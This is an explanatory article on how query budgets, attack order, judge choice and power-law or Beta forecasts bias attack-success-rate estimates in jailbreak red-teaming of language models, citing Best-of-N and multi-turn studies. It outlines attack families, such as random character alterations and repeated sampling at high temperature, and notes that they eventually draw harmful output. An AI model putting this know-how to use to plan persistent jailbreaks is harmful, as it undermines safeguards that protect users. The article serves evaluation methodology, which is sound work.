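# How Query Budgets and Attack Order Bias Red-Team Estimates of Model Robustness

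## What a capped red-team test measures

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find where it fails. Companies, government institutes and academic groups red-team AI models, especially large language models, which developers train to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons or abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Much of the work is jailbreaking, rewording or framing a harmful request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. Testers often summarize the results as a percentage, the attack success rate, and a low rate serves as evidence that the model is robust. The rate depends on the model, but also on how many attempts the tester allowed and which ones came first.

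### The parts of a test

The *target model* is the AI model under test, together with any filters around it. The tester starts with a set of *goals*, each a harmful request that the target should refuse. Public collections of goals include HarmBench, with 200 standard text requests, and JailbreakBench, with 100. An *attack* is a method of rewording or framing a goal so that the target might comply, and many testers use a fixed set of attacks, called an *attack library*. An *attempt* is one call to the target with one attack on one goal. A *judge*, usually another model but sometimes a person, then decides whether the response counts as a success.

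After a failure, the tester tries again on the same goal. The *search policy* is the rule that picks the next attack, and the *attack order* is the resulting sequence. A policy may work down a list or use earlier results to choose the next attack. A static attack keeps its original form, while the tester revises an adaptive attack in response to what the target does. The tester stops working on a goal at the first success or after B attempts, where B is the *query budget*.

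Some red teams do not need to estimate a success rate. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking. Benchmarks make it easy to compare several models on a common dataset, while red teaming takes much more human effort but can find kinds of harm that no existing dataset covers. One harmful response is enough for that purpose, and it is equally strong evidence on attempt 400 as on attempt 1. Budget and order still affect how much effort the discovery takes, and they may determine whether the team makes it at all.

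When a team wants to measure robustness, its query budget and attack order affect the estimate. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that because models' output is partly random, a single harmful response does not show how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another. To find out how often an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes, their team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, since red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

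### Success rate at a budget

The usual measure is the attack success rate at budget B, or ASR@B (some papers write Success@K). He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give a formal definition. Take n goals, and let r(i, b) equal 1 if the judge counts attempt b on goal i as a success and 0 if not. The score for goal i is the best result among its attempts:

s(i) = max[ r(i, 1), r(i, 2), …, r(i, B) ]

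The rate is the mean of these scores over all goals:

ASR@B = [ s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n) ] / n

Stopping at the first success leaves the value unchanged, because further attempts cannot lower a maximum. It only saves calls.

Suppose a tester has ten goals and a budget of five attempts at each. Three goals succeed on the first attempt and two on the fourth. Of the remaining five, one would have succeeded on the ninth attempt and the others never. ASR@1 is then 30%, ASR@5 is 50% and ASR@10 would have been 60%. The tester made 36 attempts (three, plus eight, plus twenty-five), and five of them, about 14%, succeeded. "Attack success rate" sounds like this share of attempts, but most papers use it to mean the share of goals. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes, a goal adds the same amount to the total whether it took one query or the whole budget.

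ASR@B therefore depends on the target model, the budget, the search policy, the goal set and the judge. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about harm rates in general. The observed rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model doesn't change.

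The effect can be large. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 159 HarmBench goals using Chain of Attack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation. With up to 50 interactions per goal and the attack's own judge, the attack succeeded on 81.1% of the goals. Capping it at 10 interactions lowered this to 45.9%. When three judges had to agree, the success rate was 20.8% with up to 50 interactions and 11.3% with up to 10.

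The tighter setting also changed the search policy by limiting retries and forbidding restarts, so the drop from 81.1% to 45.9% can't be attributed to the budget cap alone. Crescendo, another conversational attack, showed no such drop on GPT-5, scoring 24.1% under the generous setting and 24.8% under the tight one, so no single correction factor would convert results from one setting to the other.

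### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS position paper, argues that many published comparisons of success rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. It starts from the statistical distinction between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. If 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% of patients on the old one survive three years, those percentages are evidence for the claim that the new drug is better, but the claim is about survival among future patients. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however many patients took part.

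On their account, an attack success rate is likewise an estimate, and the threat model determines what it estimates. A threat model specifies which responses count as undesirable, the distribution from which the goals come, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including resources and information. Together with a rule for combining the attempts on each goal into one verdict, it defines a probability of success. Two observed rates support a comparison if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (the authors call this conceptual coherence) and if each rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). Judge errors and badly chosen goals both threaten measurement validity. The authors examined ten requests that an earlier study had classified as forbidden political activities, and found only one where compliance would clearly have broken the policy.

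Their main example of failed coherence comes from a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The study's own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It scored 89%. The rival method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to append to the request, and it scored 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

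The study generated very different numbers of responses for the two methods. For Generation Exploitation, it drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model selected the most promising one, and the judge evaluated only that response. For the rival method, the study ran 500 optimisation steps and generated one response using the final string. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the rival's 31% is a single-response rate.

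The gap in chances matters because small probabilities accumulate. Let p be the *per-attempt success probability*, the chance that a single attempt on a given goal succeeds. If attempts are independent and p stays constant, the chance of at least one success in B attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^B

With p = 0.01 and B = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so a goal that one response in a hundred achieves will almost always count as reached. By the same formula, a uniform chance of less than 0.6% per response would be enough to produce a score of 89%.

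The published figures don't show whether Generation Exploitation is the weaker method, and no later calculation on them can. A single-response rate of 31% might mean that 31% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, in which case 392 tries would still give 31%, or it might mean that every goal has a 31% chance, in which case 392 tries would give practically 100%. Only attempt-by-attempt records could distinguish these cases. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which takes 392 of the 500 strings that the rival method produced along the way and counts a goal as reached if any of them works.

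A comparison between attacks with unequal numbers of responses is still usable if the attack with fewer responses wins. If an attack with one response had beaten an attack with 392, for example, giving both the same number could only have widened the winner's lead. In the Llama 2 comparison, the attack with more responses won, so its lead may come partly from the extra chances.

### What repetition alone achieves

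Chouldechova and colleagues then asked how much of the reported gain came from varying the settings rather than from repetition. For each of the same 100 requests, they drew 49 responses under each of the 49 settings and under two added settings with higher temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. On the 13B model, the single-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random.

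The histograms of success per request explain the difference. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These shifts roughly cancel out in the average for one response, but not over 49 responses, because the requests raised slightly above zero now usually succeed at least once.

In a further experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues revisited a comparison by Junjie Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 tries per request but used a baseline of one response to the unmodified request. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison, the baseline success rate was 31%. It rose to 83% when Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each unmodified request 50 times at temperature 2.0. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%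 on this model, and most had scored below 60%.

This is strong evidence that comparison with a one-response baseline exaggerates the advantage of any method that gets 50 chances. It is weaker evidence about the exact ranking, since the two teams used different judges. The temperature of 2.0 is also twice the highest value that Huang and colleagues had tried, and the authors consider some of the 160 requests harmless. They recommend that anyone who scores a new attack on many chances should show that it beats plain repetition. Best-of-N sampling, a harder baseline, tries N random variants of one prompt and counts a success if any of them works.

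A later experiment removes the doubt about temperature. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at temperature 0.8, the default of the software they used. Their strictest judge had found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 it counted 50% of the requests as successful. An informal check by hand gave about 42%, and a crude judge that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases gave 100%. The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge, but repetition raises it substantially even under the stricter assessments.

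### Why testers cap attempts, and what the cap covers

Each attempt takes time and money. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) starts from a library of 30 attacks. Trying all of them on the 100 JailbreakBench requests would take 3,000 attempts for each pairing of a model with a defence, and the total grows with every new attack, model or filter. A cap of five attempts per request reduces the maximum to 500 but leaves at least 25 of the 30 attacks untried on each request. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which studies the misuse of AI agents over several turns of conversation, assumes that attackers and defenders both have limited time, computing power and money. It caps both the number of strategies and the number of turns within each.

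Access is also limited. He and colleagues note that commercial providers impose quotas and rate limits, and that repeated hostile queries may lead to warnings, restrictions or account suspension. If a cap is set at the point where a provider would shut the account, real attackers face the same limit unless they open several accounts. But a cap set because the tester ran out of money for tokens gives no information about real attackers. Testers may choose the same B for either reason.

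A cap can also apply either to each goal or to the whole test. ASR@B as defined above allows up to B attempts per goal, and any attempts left over after an early success go unused. A total budget lets the tester divide attempts among goals at will. In the example with ten goals, a cap of five per goal left 14 of the 50 possible attempts unused. Under a total budget of 50, a tester who correctly guessed which of the five unreached goals needed the fewest further attempts could have used four more on it and raised the score from 50% to 60%. The search policy then has to cover the choice of goals as well as attacks, and the same number of attempts can produce a different rate.

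*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) covers a parallel case in network security, in which an attacker has a fixed total budget and some of the machines are decoys. One policy picks a machine at random for every attempt. Another divides the budget evenly and stays with each machine until its share runs out or the machine proves to be real or fake. A third uses a decoy detector to guide how it allocates the budget. At one tight budget, the third policy's advantage came mainly from putting more effort into productive machines, since all three policies wasted about the same amount on decoys.

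Total query budgets suit tests meant to find vulnerabilities. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one budget for the entire run and reports, among other results, the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time. That is a sensible measure of a search tool, but it cannot be compared with an ASR@B because it has no fixed list of goals as a denominator. Unless stated otherwise, B means the cap per goal.

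### Bias relative to a stated attacker

A capped test can accurately estimate its own ASR@B. The estimate is biased when someone uses it for a different quantity, usually the success rate of an attacker with different resources. Bias here means the difference between the reported rate and the rate a specified attacker would achieve against the same target on the same goals. It does not imply that the tester was careless or dishonest. Testing more goals reduces random error but does not remove the bias, because the mismatch between tester and attacker remains.

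Under their strictest judge, Nguyen and colleagues found a single-response attack success rate of 0% for a Llama 2 model. That figure is accurate for an attacker who asks once but 50 percentage points too low for one who is willing to ask 100 times. A best-of-100 figure can also mislead, because it overstates the danger from an attacker whose account the provider closes after three suspicious requests.

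The more common worry seems to be that a capped test understates the attack success rate, since attackers may keep trying for longer than evaluators do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, concluded from its experiments on hijacking AI agents that testing over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. NIST reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models in a public competition whose data the center helped analyse. A test with five attempts per goal is a poor guide to what a crowd of that size could do, though it may represent a casual user fairly well. The bias in a reported rate has no definite size or direction until someone specifies which attacker the test is meant to represent.

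## How measured success grows with the number of attempts

Under the formula for repeated attempts on one goal, 1 − (1 − p)^B, each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. For small p, the chance of at least one success passes one half after roughly 0.7/p attempts, which is about 70 attempts at p = 0.01 and 700 at p = 0.001.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that this calculation may not apply to adaptive attacks or to sets of goals that differ in difficulty. Real sets do differ, and how difficulty varies within them largely determines how the success rate changes as the budget grows.

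### Goals of unequal difficulty

Write p(i) for the per-attempt success probability on goal i. The expected success rate is then

ASR@B = 1 − the average over all goals of (1 − p(i))^B

Three imaginary target models, all with a success rate of 10% at one attempt, show how much the spread of p matters.

| Target model | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
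| Half the goals have p = 0.19, half have p = 0.01 | 10% | 49% | 82% |
| A tenth of the goals always succeed, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A tester with a budget of one attempt per request could not tell these models apart, but one with a budget of 100 would conclude that the top-row model has no working defence and that the bottom-row model resists nine requests in ten, however often someone repeats them.

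The rows fall in this order because the failure chance (1 − p)^B is a convex function of p, so spreading p out across goals while keeping the same average can only raise the average failure rate. Putting a measured ASR@1 into the one-goal formula therefore gives the highest success rate that repetition could produce, and the real rate will be lower unless all goals are equally hard.

The middle row also shows why growth slows down. Early attempts succeed mostly on the easy goals, which leaves the hard ones. After ten attempts, 88% of the unreached goals are hard, and the eleventh attempt on an unreached goal succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 10% for the first attempt, even though the model has not changed and no goal has become harder. A hundred attempts would reach 82% of the goals, but a tester who saw successes become rarer might conclude earlier that the attack was exhausted.

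### Where the power law comes from

Several later studies of this question reuse data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench goals, randomly altering the characters of the request each time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% of the goals. With random alterations, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. If every goal had the same per-attempt success probability p, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply more than 99% after 1,000, so the measured rate rose far more slowly than the one-goal formula predicts.

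For many models the curve had a regular shape. When Hughes and colleagues plotted −log(ASR) against the number of attempts, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line. They fitted a power law, which in the notation used here (they write N for B) is

−log(ASR@B) = a × B^(−b)

The left side, −log(ASR), is zero when the attack has reached every goal. At high success rates it nearly equals the share of goals not yet reached. At an ASR of 90%, for example, it is 0.105. The exponent b determines how fast it falls as the budget grows. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet correspond to a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the budget cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half.

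Hughes and colleagues used the fit to predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text attacks and 4.6 points across text, image and audio attacks combined. The forecasts were too low for models whose final success rate was high.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this regularity is puzzling, because the failure rate on each goal should fall exponentially with more attempts, which is much faster than a power law. They checked this on the jailbreaking data and on language models' repeated attempts at mathematics problems. In both, the failure rate on each goal or problem did fall exponentially, and only the average followed a power law.

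Their explanation is that the power law comes from goals with very small p. After B attempts, most goals with p well above 1/B have been reached and most with p well below 1/B have not, so the unreached share is roughly the share of goals with p below 1/B. If halving this threshold always cuts the share of goals below it by the same factor, then doubling the budget cuts the unreached share by that factor too, which is a power law.

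Schaeffer and colleagues proved the exact version. If the density of goals near p = 0 behaves like C × p^(b−1), then for large budgets −log(ASR@B) approaches C × Γ(b) × B^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the density has this form near zero.

The explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta on which success rose faster than any power law. Every goal succeeded within the sampling budget, and the data contained no long tail of tiny success probabilities to slow the rise in average success.

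Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why so many benchmarks have such a tail. One is that designers deliberately spread the difficulty of their problems, and the other is that researchers take more interest in results that show a neat pattern. If the first is right, the exponent depends on the choice of goals as much as on the target model, and the same model could have a different growth rate on a different goal set.

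### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

The practical use of these laws is to estimate what an attacker with 1,000 attempts would achieve from a test that made only 100. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why extending the fitted straight line often gives inaccurate estimates. (Pass@k is the name for ASR@B in tests of useful abilities.) Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal variance, but the points along the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their variances differ.

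The failure rate may also be the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly. The large term dominates at small budgets, so a regression fitted there matches its slope, but the small term determines the failure rate at larger budgets. Extending the regression line therefore overstates the attacker's eventual success. In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, the extended line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

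They instead estimate the distribution of p across goals and calculate the curve from it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea for jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, which is also the expected ASR@1, is α/(α + β). When α is small, many goals have p near 0.

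Averaging (1 − p)^B over a Beta distribution gives the exact share of goals still unreached:

1 − ASR@B = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + B) / Γ(α + β + B)]

For large B the second bracket is close to B^(−α), which leaves

ASR@B ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × B^(−α)

So α is the exponent of the power law. Doubling the budget multiplies the unreached share by 2^(−α), whatever β is. The approximation is accurate to about one percentage point at 20 or more attempts for the parameter values that Feng and colleagues usually found.

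The estimation has three steps. The tester first makes n attempts on every goal, without stopping at a success, and counts the successes on each. The second step finds the α and β under which those counts are most likely. The calculation treats each count as a chance outcome of n trials with an unknown p, so a goal with no successes in 100 attempts can still have a p of 0.002. In the third step the tester starts from the measured rate at n and extends it with the fitted exponent:

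ASR@B ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/B)^α

With a measured ASR@100 of 80% and an α of 0.37, for example, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 91.5%.

Feng and colleagues compared this with a simpler baseline that uses each goal's observed success rate as its true p in the one-goal formula. The baseline assigns p = 0 to every goal without a success and so predicts that it will never succeed, which is a serious mistake at large budgets. For example, a goal with p = 0.002 has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts but an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

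The comparison covered three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges on 159 HarmBench goals. The true rates were established from 10,000 stored attempts per goal. When predicting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per goal, the baseline was off by 12.04 percentage points on average and the new method by 1.66. The new method's largest error was about 6 points, for random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges, where the true rate was 88.6%, the new method's forecast 82.5% and the baseline's 67.0%.

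The same calculation can also estimate how many attempts a target success rate requires. For character changes against Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast based on 200 attempts per goal was that a 95% success rate would take 466 attempts, and the measured number was 484. In the other two cases that Feng and colleagues report, the forecasts were less accurate, at 382 attempts when the measured number was 320 and 197 when it was 223.

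The attack that does best at one attempt may not do best with a larger budget. A model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better against GPT-4.1-mini at one attempt than random character changes did, but the character changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The fitted parameters were α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for the trained attack, which corresponds to an ASR@1 of 27%, and α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for the character changes, which corresponds to 15%. With these parameters, the trained attack nearly always works on many goals and nearly always fails on many others, so repeating it helps little. At 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 75% for the trained attack and 93% for the character changes. Whether a test is capped at one attempt or at 100 would therefore change which attack looks more dangerous to the developer.

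The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, and Feng and colleagues tested how well it fits. Nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge passed the test. The other three tended to have too many goals with success rates near 0 or 1, but their forecasts were still fairly accurate.

A more basic limitation is that under a Beta distribution no goal has a p of exactly zero, so the success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. But some goals may be impossible for a given attack, for instance because a filter blocks every version of the request. Feng and colleagues extend the model to this case by letting a fraction π of the goals have p = 0, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. A small sample gives little information about π, because goals with p = 0 and p = 0.0001 look the same in nearly every run of 100 attempts.

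All of these forecasts also assume that p stays fixed across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which later attempts build on earlier responses. They also note that even unlimited data would not remove the error if the Beta family does not match the goals in the benchmark.

### Whether the exponent stays fixed

Extrapolation is easy if the exponent is constant, but Biroli (2026) disputes in *Escaping Alignment* that it is. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 goals from AdvBench, another public collection, on two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, and measured the local exponent, which is the slope of the curve at a given budget on logarithmic axes. On the model with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.63 at 300, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. Under a Beta distribution, the local exponent also rises at first but then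 settles at α. The measured exponent was still rising at the largest budget.

The difference adds up over a long extrapolation. If the exponent stayed at 0.49, about 19% of the goals still unreached at 100 attempts would remain unreached at 3,000. With the exponents Biroli measured, about 10% of them would.

Biroli proposes that p follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Under a Beta distribution, each tenfold reduction in p cuts the share of goals below that level by about the same factor, whereas under a log-normal distribution this factor grows as p falls, because a bell curve thins out ever faster away from its centre. Very hard goals are therefore rarer than a power law implies, and the exponent increases roughly with the logarithm of the budget.

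Biroli derives the log-normal shape from a physical model in which a harmful response must cross an energy barrier whose height varies by goal. Accepting the shape doesn't require accepting the physical model. For attacks that draw one response per altered prompt, the curve depends only on the mean and spread of the barrier heights.

Biroli fitted the model on 100 altered versions of each goal and predicted the results for up to 10,000. Error was the difference between the predicted and observed base-10 logarithms of the unreached share. For the log-normal law, it averaged 0.09 on both Qwen models, which means the forecasts missed the unreached share by a factor of about 1.2. For the Beta law of Feng and colleagues, it averaged 0.22 and 0.29, or factors of about 1.7 and 2. The log-normal law also did better with a stricter judge and when two judges had to agree.

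On a second goal set, 200 goals from HarmBench, the advantage was smaller, 0.11 against 0.19. Under the stricter labels for this set, at least 86 of the 200 goals never succeeded in 1,950 attempts, and all the laws fitted about equally well.

This is good evidence about the shape of the distribution but weaker evidence about forecasting from small tests. Biroli's fit used 30,000 responses per goal (300 for each of the 100 altered versions), while Feng and colleagues used 100. Most of Biroli's runs, including the long ones, added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outside attacker cannot do. A shorter experiment with character changes gave the same form of distribution but did not extend to 10,000 attempts. Both target models are small, and neither study tested the leading commercial models of its time.

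Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported in 2026 that the power law gives way to exponential growth at very large budgets. Biroli attributes this apparent change to the finite number of goals. With 400 goals, the average is a sum of 400 exponentials. Once almost all the other goals have succeeded, the hardest one dominates what is left, so the curve follows the one-goal formula again. On the smaller Qwen model, this happened after roughly 100 attempts under a lenient judge. The change came later in larger random subsets of the goals, which is consistent with the test set, rather than the model, causing it.

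The judge matters more as budgets grow, because its false positives accumulate just as real successes do. Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand. On the smaller model, only 14% of the responses that the lenient judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those that the stricter judge flagged. On the 20 hardest goals, 2 of the 97 hand-labelled responses that only the lenient judge flagged were harmful. Its false-positive rate on those goals was about 1.4% per response. At that rate, a goal the attack can never achieve has a 76% chance of counting as a success within 100 attempts. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by manually reviewing every response their judge flagged.

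The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten and were usually within about two points. Over that range, a slowly drifting exponent looks almost constant, particularly since their third step starts from a measured rate. Over a factor of a hundred, the drift is large enough that assuming a fixed exponent makes the target model look more robust than it is. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues report that their remaining errors are mostly underestimates of the success rate, and the straight-line forecasts of Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models that proved most vulnerable.

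The error can also go in the opposite direction. If some goals are truly impossible, both laws overstate success at large budgets, since both eventually reach 100%. Which error is larger depends on goals whose p is far below 1/n, and a test with n attempts gives almost no information about them. A goal with p = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts and a 63% chance of showing at least one in 10,000. Experiments directly support extending a curve tenfold, at least for repeated random variation on the models tested. Extending it a hundredfold relies on an assumed shape for the tail, so it would be sensible to calculate the forecast under more than one assumed shape.

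### Estimating the curve within the tested budget

No assumption about the distribution of p is necessary for budgets up to the number of attempts actually made. Suppose a tester has stored n attempts on a goal, of which c succeeded. The estimated chance of at least one success in B attempts, for any B up to n, is

1 − C(n − c, B) / C(n, B)

Here C(n, B) is the number of ways to choose B attempts out of n, and C(n − c, B) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The formula therefore gives the share of all possible selections of B attempts that include at least one success. It is also the average result over every possible order of the n attempts. Mark Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for models that write code.

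If 20 attempts succeed only on the 7th and 15th, a tester who looked only at the first five would record a failure. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 attempts, 8,568 contain no success, so the order-averaged estimate is 45%. Putting the observed rate of 2 in 20 into the one-goal formula gives 41%, a shortcut that underestimates on average. The expected position of the first success in a random order is (n + 1)/(c + 1), which is 7 here.

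Averaging over orders makes good use of the data when B is well below n. When B equals n, every order gives the same estimate, which is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. Kazdan and colleagues derive the variance for B = 1 and B = n. For a goal with p = 0.01 and 100 stored attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.01 at B = 1 and 0.48 at B = 100. For an easier goal with p = 0.1, the estimate at B = 1 is noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 compared with 0.005 at B = 100, because a hundred attempts almost always include a success. Averaging over many goals and storing more attempts per goal both reduce the noise in either case, so a tester who mainly cares about ASR@10 would benefit from storing more than ten attempts per goal.

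The method assumes that attempts are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This holds when every run on a given task has the same independent chance of success, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses exchangeability to derive the estimator's distribution for a finite number of runs. Repeated random variants of one prompt meet the condition, but a sequence of different attacks does not. For such a sequence, averaging over orders describes a tester who picks the attacks at random.

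### Attempts that differ only on paper

The order-averaged formula is arithmetically correct for any set of stored attempts, but the result may not describe an attacker's chances. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Depth, Not Breadth* that the attempts must be "genuinely different", and that the difference can come only from randomness in the attack, the target model or its defences. Without any such randomness, repeated attempts all produce the same result.

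Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own experiments. One of their attacks used a fixed template, so it produced the same prompt every time, and they had run the target model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The stored responses still differed slightly because of small irregularities in how the hardware processes requests in batches. They were all real responses from the model, so nothing looked wrong on inspection. Zhang and colleagues then set the temperature to 1.0 for all attacks and reran all the experiments. In a related result, Hughes and colleagues had found that repeating an unaltered text request 500 times at temperature 0 hardly raised the success rate.

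Zhang and colleagues propose detecting the fault by counting the distinct responses to each goal, taking the median over goals and dividing by the number of attempts. In their main experiments after the repair, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. They recommend treating a low value as a warning rather than an error, because a working filter usually returns the same refusal text each time it blocks a request.

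However, a high ratio does not prove that the attempts are independent. Responses to the same prompt can differ in wording and still share most of their chance of success. Suppose that half of an attack's random variants have a 20% chance of success per response and the other half have none. The 20% is realistic, since Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt that had succeeded once produced a harmful response again about a fifth of the time. The chance of at least one success in ten responses is then 65% if each response comes from a fresh variant, but 45% if all ten come from one randomly chosen variant, even if their texts all differ.

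Biroli proves that, for any goal, several responses to one variant are never more likely to include a success than the same number of responses, each to a different variant. The gap grows as the variants differ more. Therefore, 100 distinct responses can correspond to quite different success rates, depending on how many prompts produced them.

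## How attack order changes the score under a cap

The attacks in a library can differ widely in how often they work, unlike random variants of one prompt. Under a tight cap, their order determines which ones are tried on the target model.

### Only the first B attacks count

If a tester runs a fixed library of static attacks, each at most once per goal, against a target model that does not change between attempts, then any two orders that put the same B attacks first have the same ASR@B. This is because the score for a goal is the maximum of the first B results, and a maximum does not depend on the order of its terms. Under a cap of five, swapping the second and fourth attacks does not change the score, but swapping the fifth and sixth can, because the sixth attack is then tested in place of the fifth.

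Choosing an order thus amounts to choosing a set of B attacks. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* defines the task as finding the order that maximises the chance that at least one of the first B attacks works. With its library of 30 attacks and a cap of five, there are about 17 million ways to fill the first five places but only 142,506 different sets. A single run also gives the scores for smaller caps, since ASR@1 depends only on the first attack and ASR@3 only on the first three.

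The argument requires each attack to have the same chance of success no matter when the tester uses it. It also requires static attacks, because reordering an adaptive attack's attempts would change them. The attacks don't have to succeed independently. Even if two attacks always succeeded on the same goals, the maximum would not depend on which came first, though the overlap would affect which set of attacks is best.

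Under a cap of five attempts, a tester running an adaptive attack can still choose which five to make. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request, first as five separate searches of up to five rounds each and then as a single search of up to five rounds. They also raised the number of responses from one to five for a rival attack that uses a fixed fictional scenario. On Vicuna-7B, an open model, the rewriting attack went from 32 percentage points ahead to 50 points behind. Five separate searches of one round each would also have fitted the cap and might have scored differently. The experiment changed the number and arrangement of attempts together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

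### A library of four attacks

Suppose a library contains four attacks that succeed on any goal with probabilities 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, independently of one another, and the cap is two attacks per goal. If the two strongest attacks come first, the expected success rate is 1 − 0.60 × 0.80, or 52%. If the two weakest come first, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. A random order makes all six pairs equally likely, and their average success rate is about 35%. Without the cap, running all four attacks gives 59%.

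| Cap | Best order | Average over random orders | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | 52% | 35% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 57% | 48% | 32% |
| 4 | 59% | 59% | 59% |

The target model is the same in every cell. The gap between the best and worst orders is widest, at 37.5 points, with a cap of two. It disappears at a cap of four because every order then includes the whole library. The gap can be larger with a larger library. With 30 attacks and a cap of five, *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* reports 77% on GPT-5.2 for attacks sorted by past success and 19% for a random order.

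The order of attacks within the cap changes the number of attempts but not the share of goals on which an attack succeeds. With the two strongest attacks first, that share is 52% in either order, but the tester makes an average of 1.6 attempts per goal if the 0.40 attack is first and 1.8 if the 0.20 attack is first. For the whole library, the average is 2.5 attempts from strongest to weakest and 3.5 in the reverse order. The share of attempts that succeed therefore depends on order even when the set of attacks is the same. Under the cap of two, it is 32.5% with the 0.40 attack first and 29% with the 0.20 attack first.

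### Tests that run every attack

Attack order does not change the score in AutoAttack, an older test for image classifiers that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four fixed attacks that search for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong category. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example. A tester can save time by running the fastest attack first and skipping the images it breaks, but the same images end up broken in any order. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, is therefore the same too.

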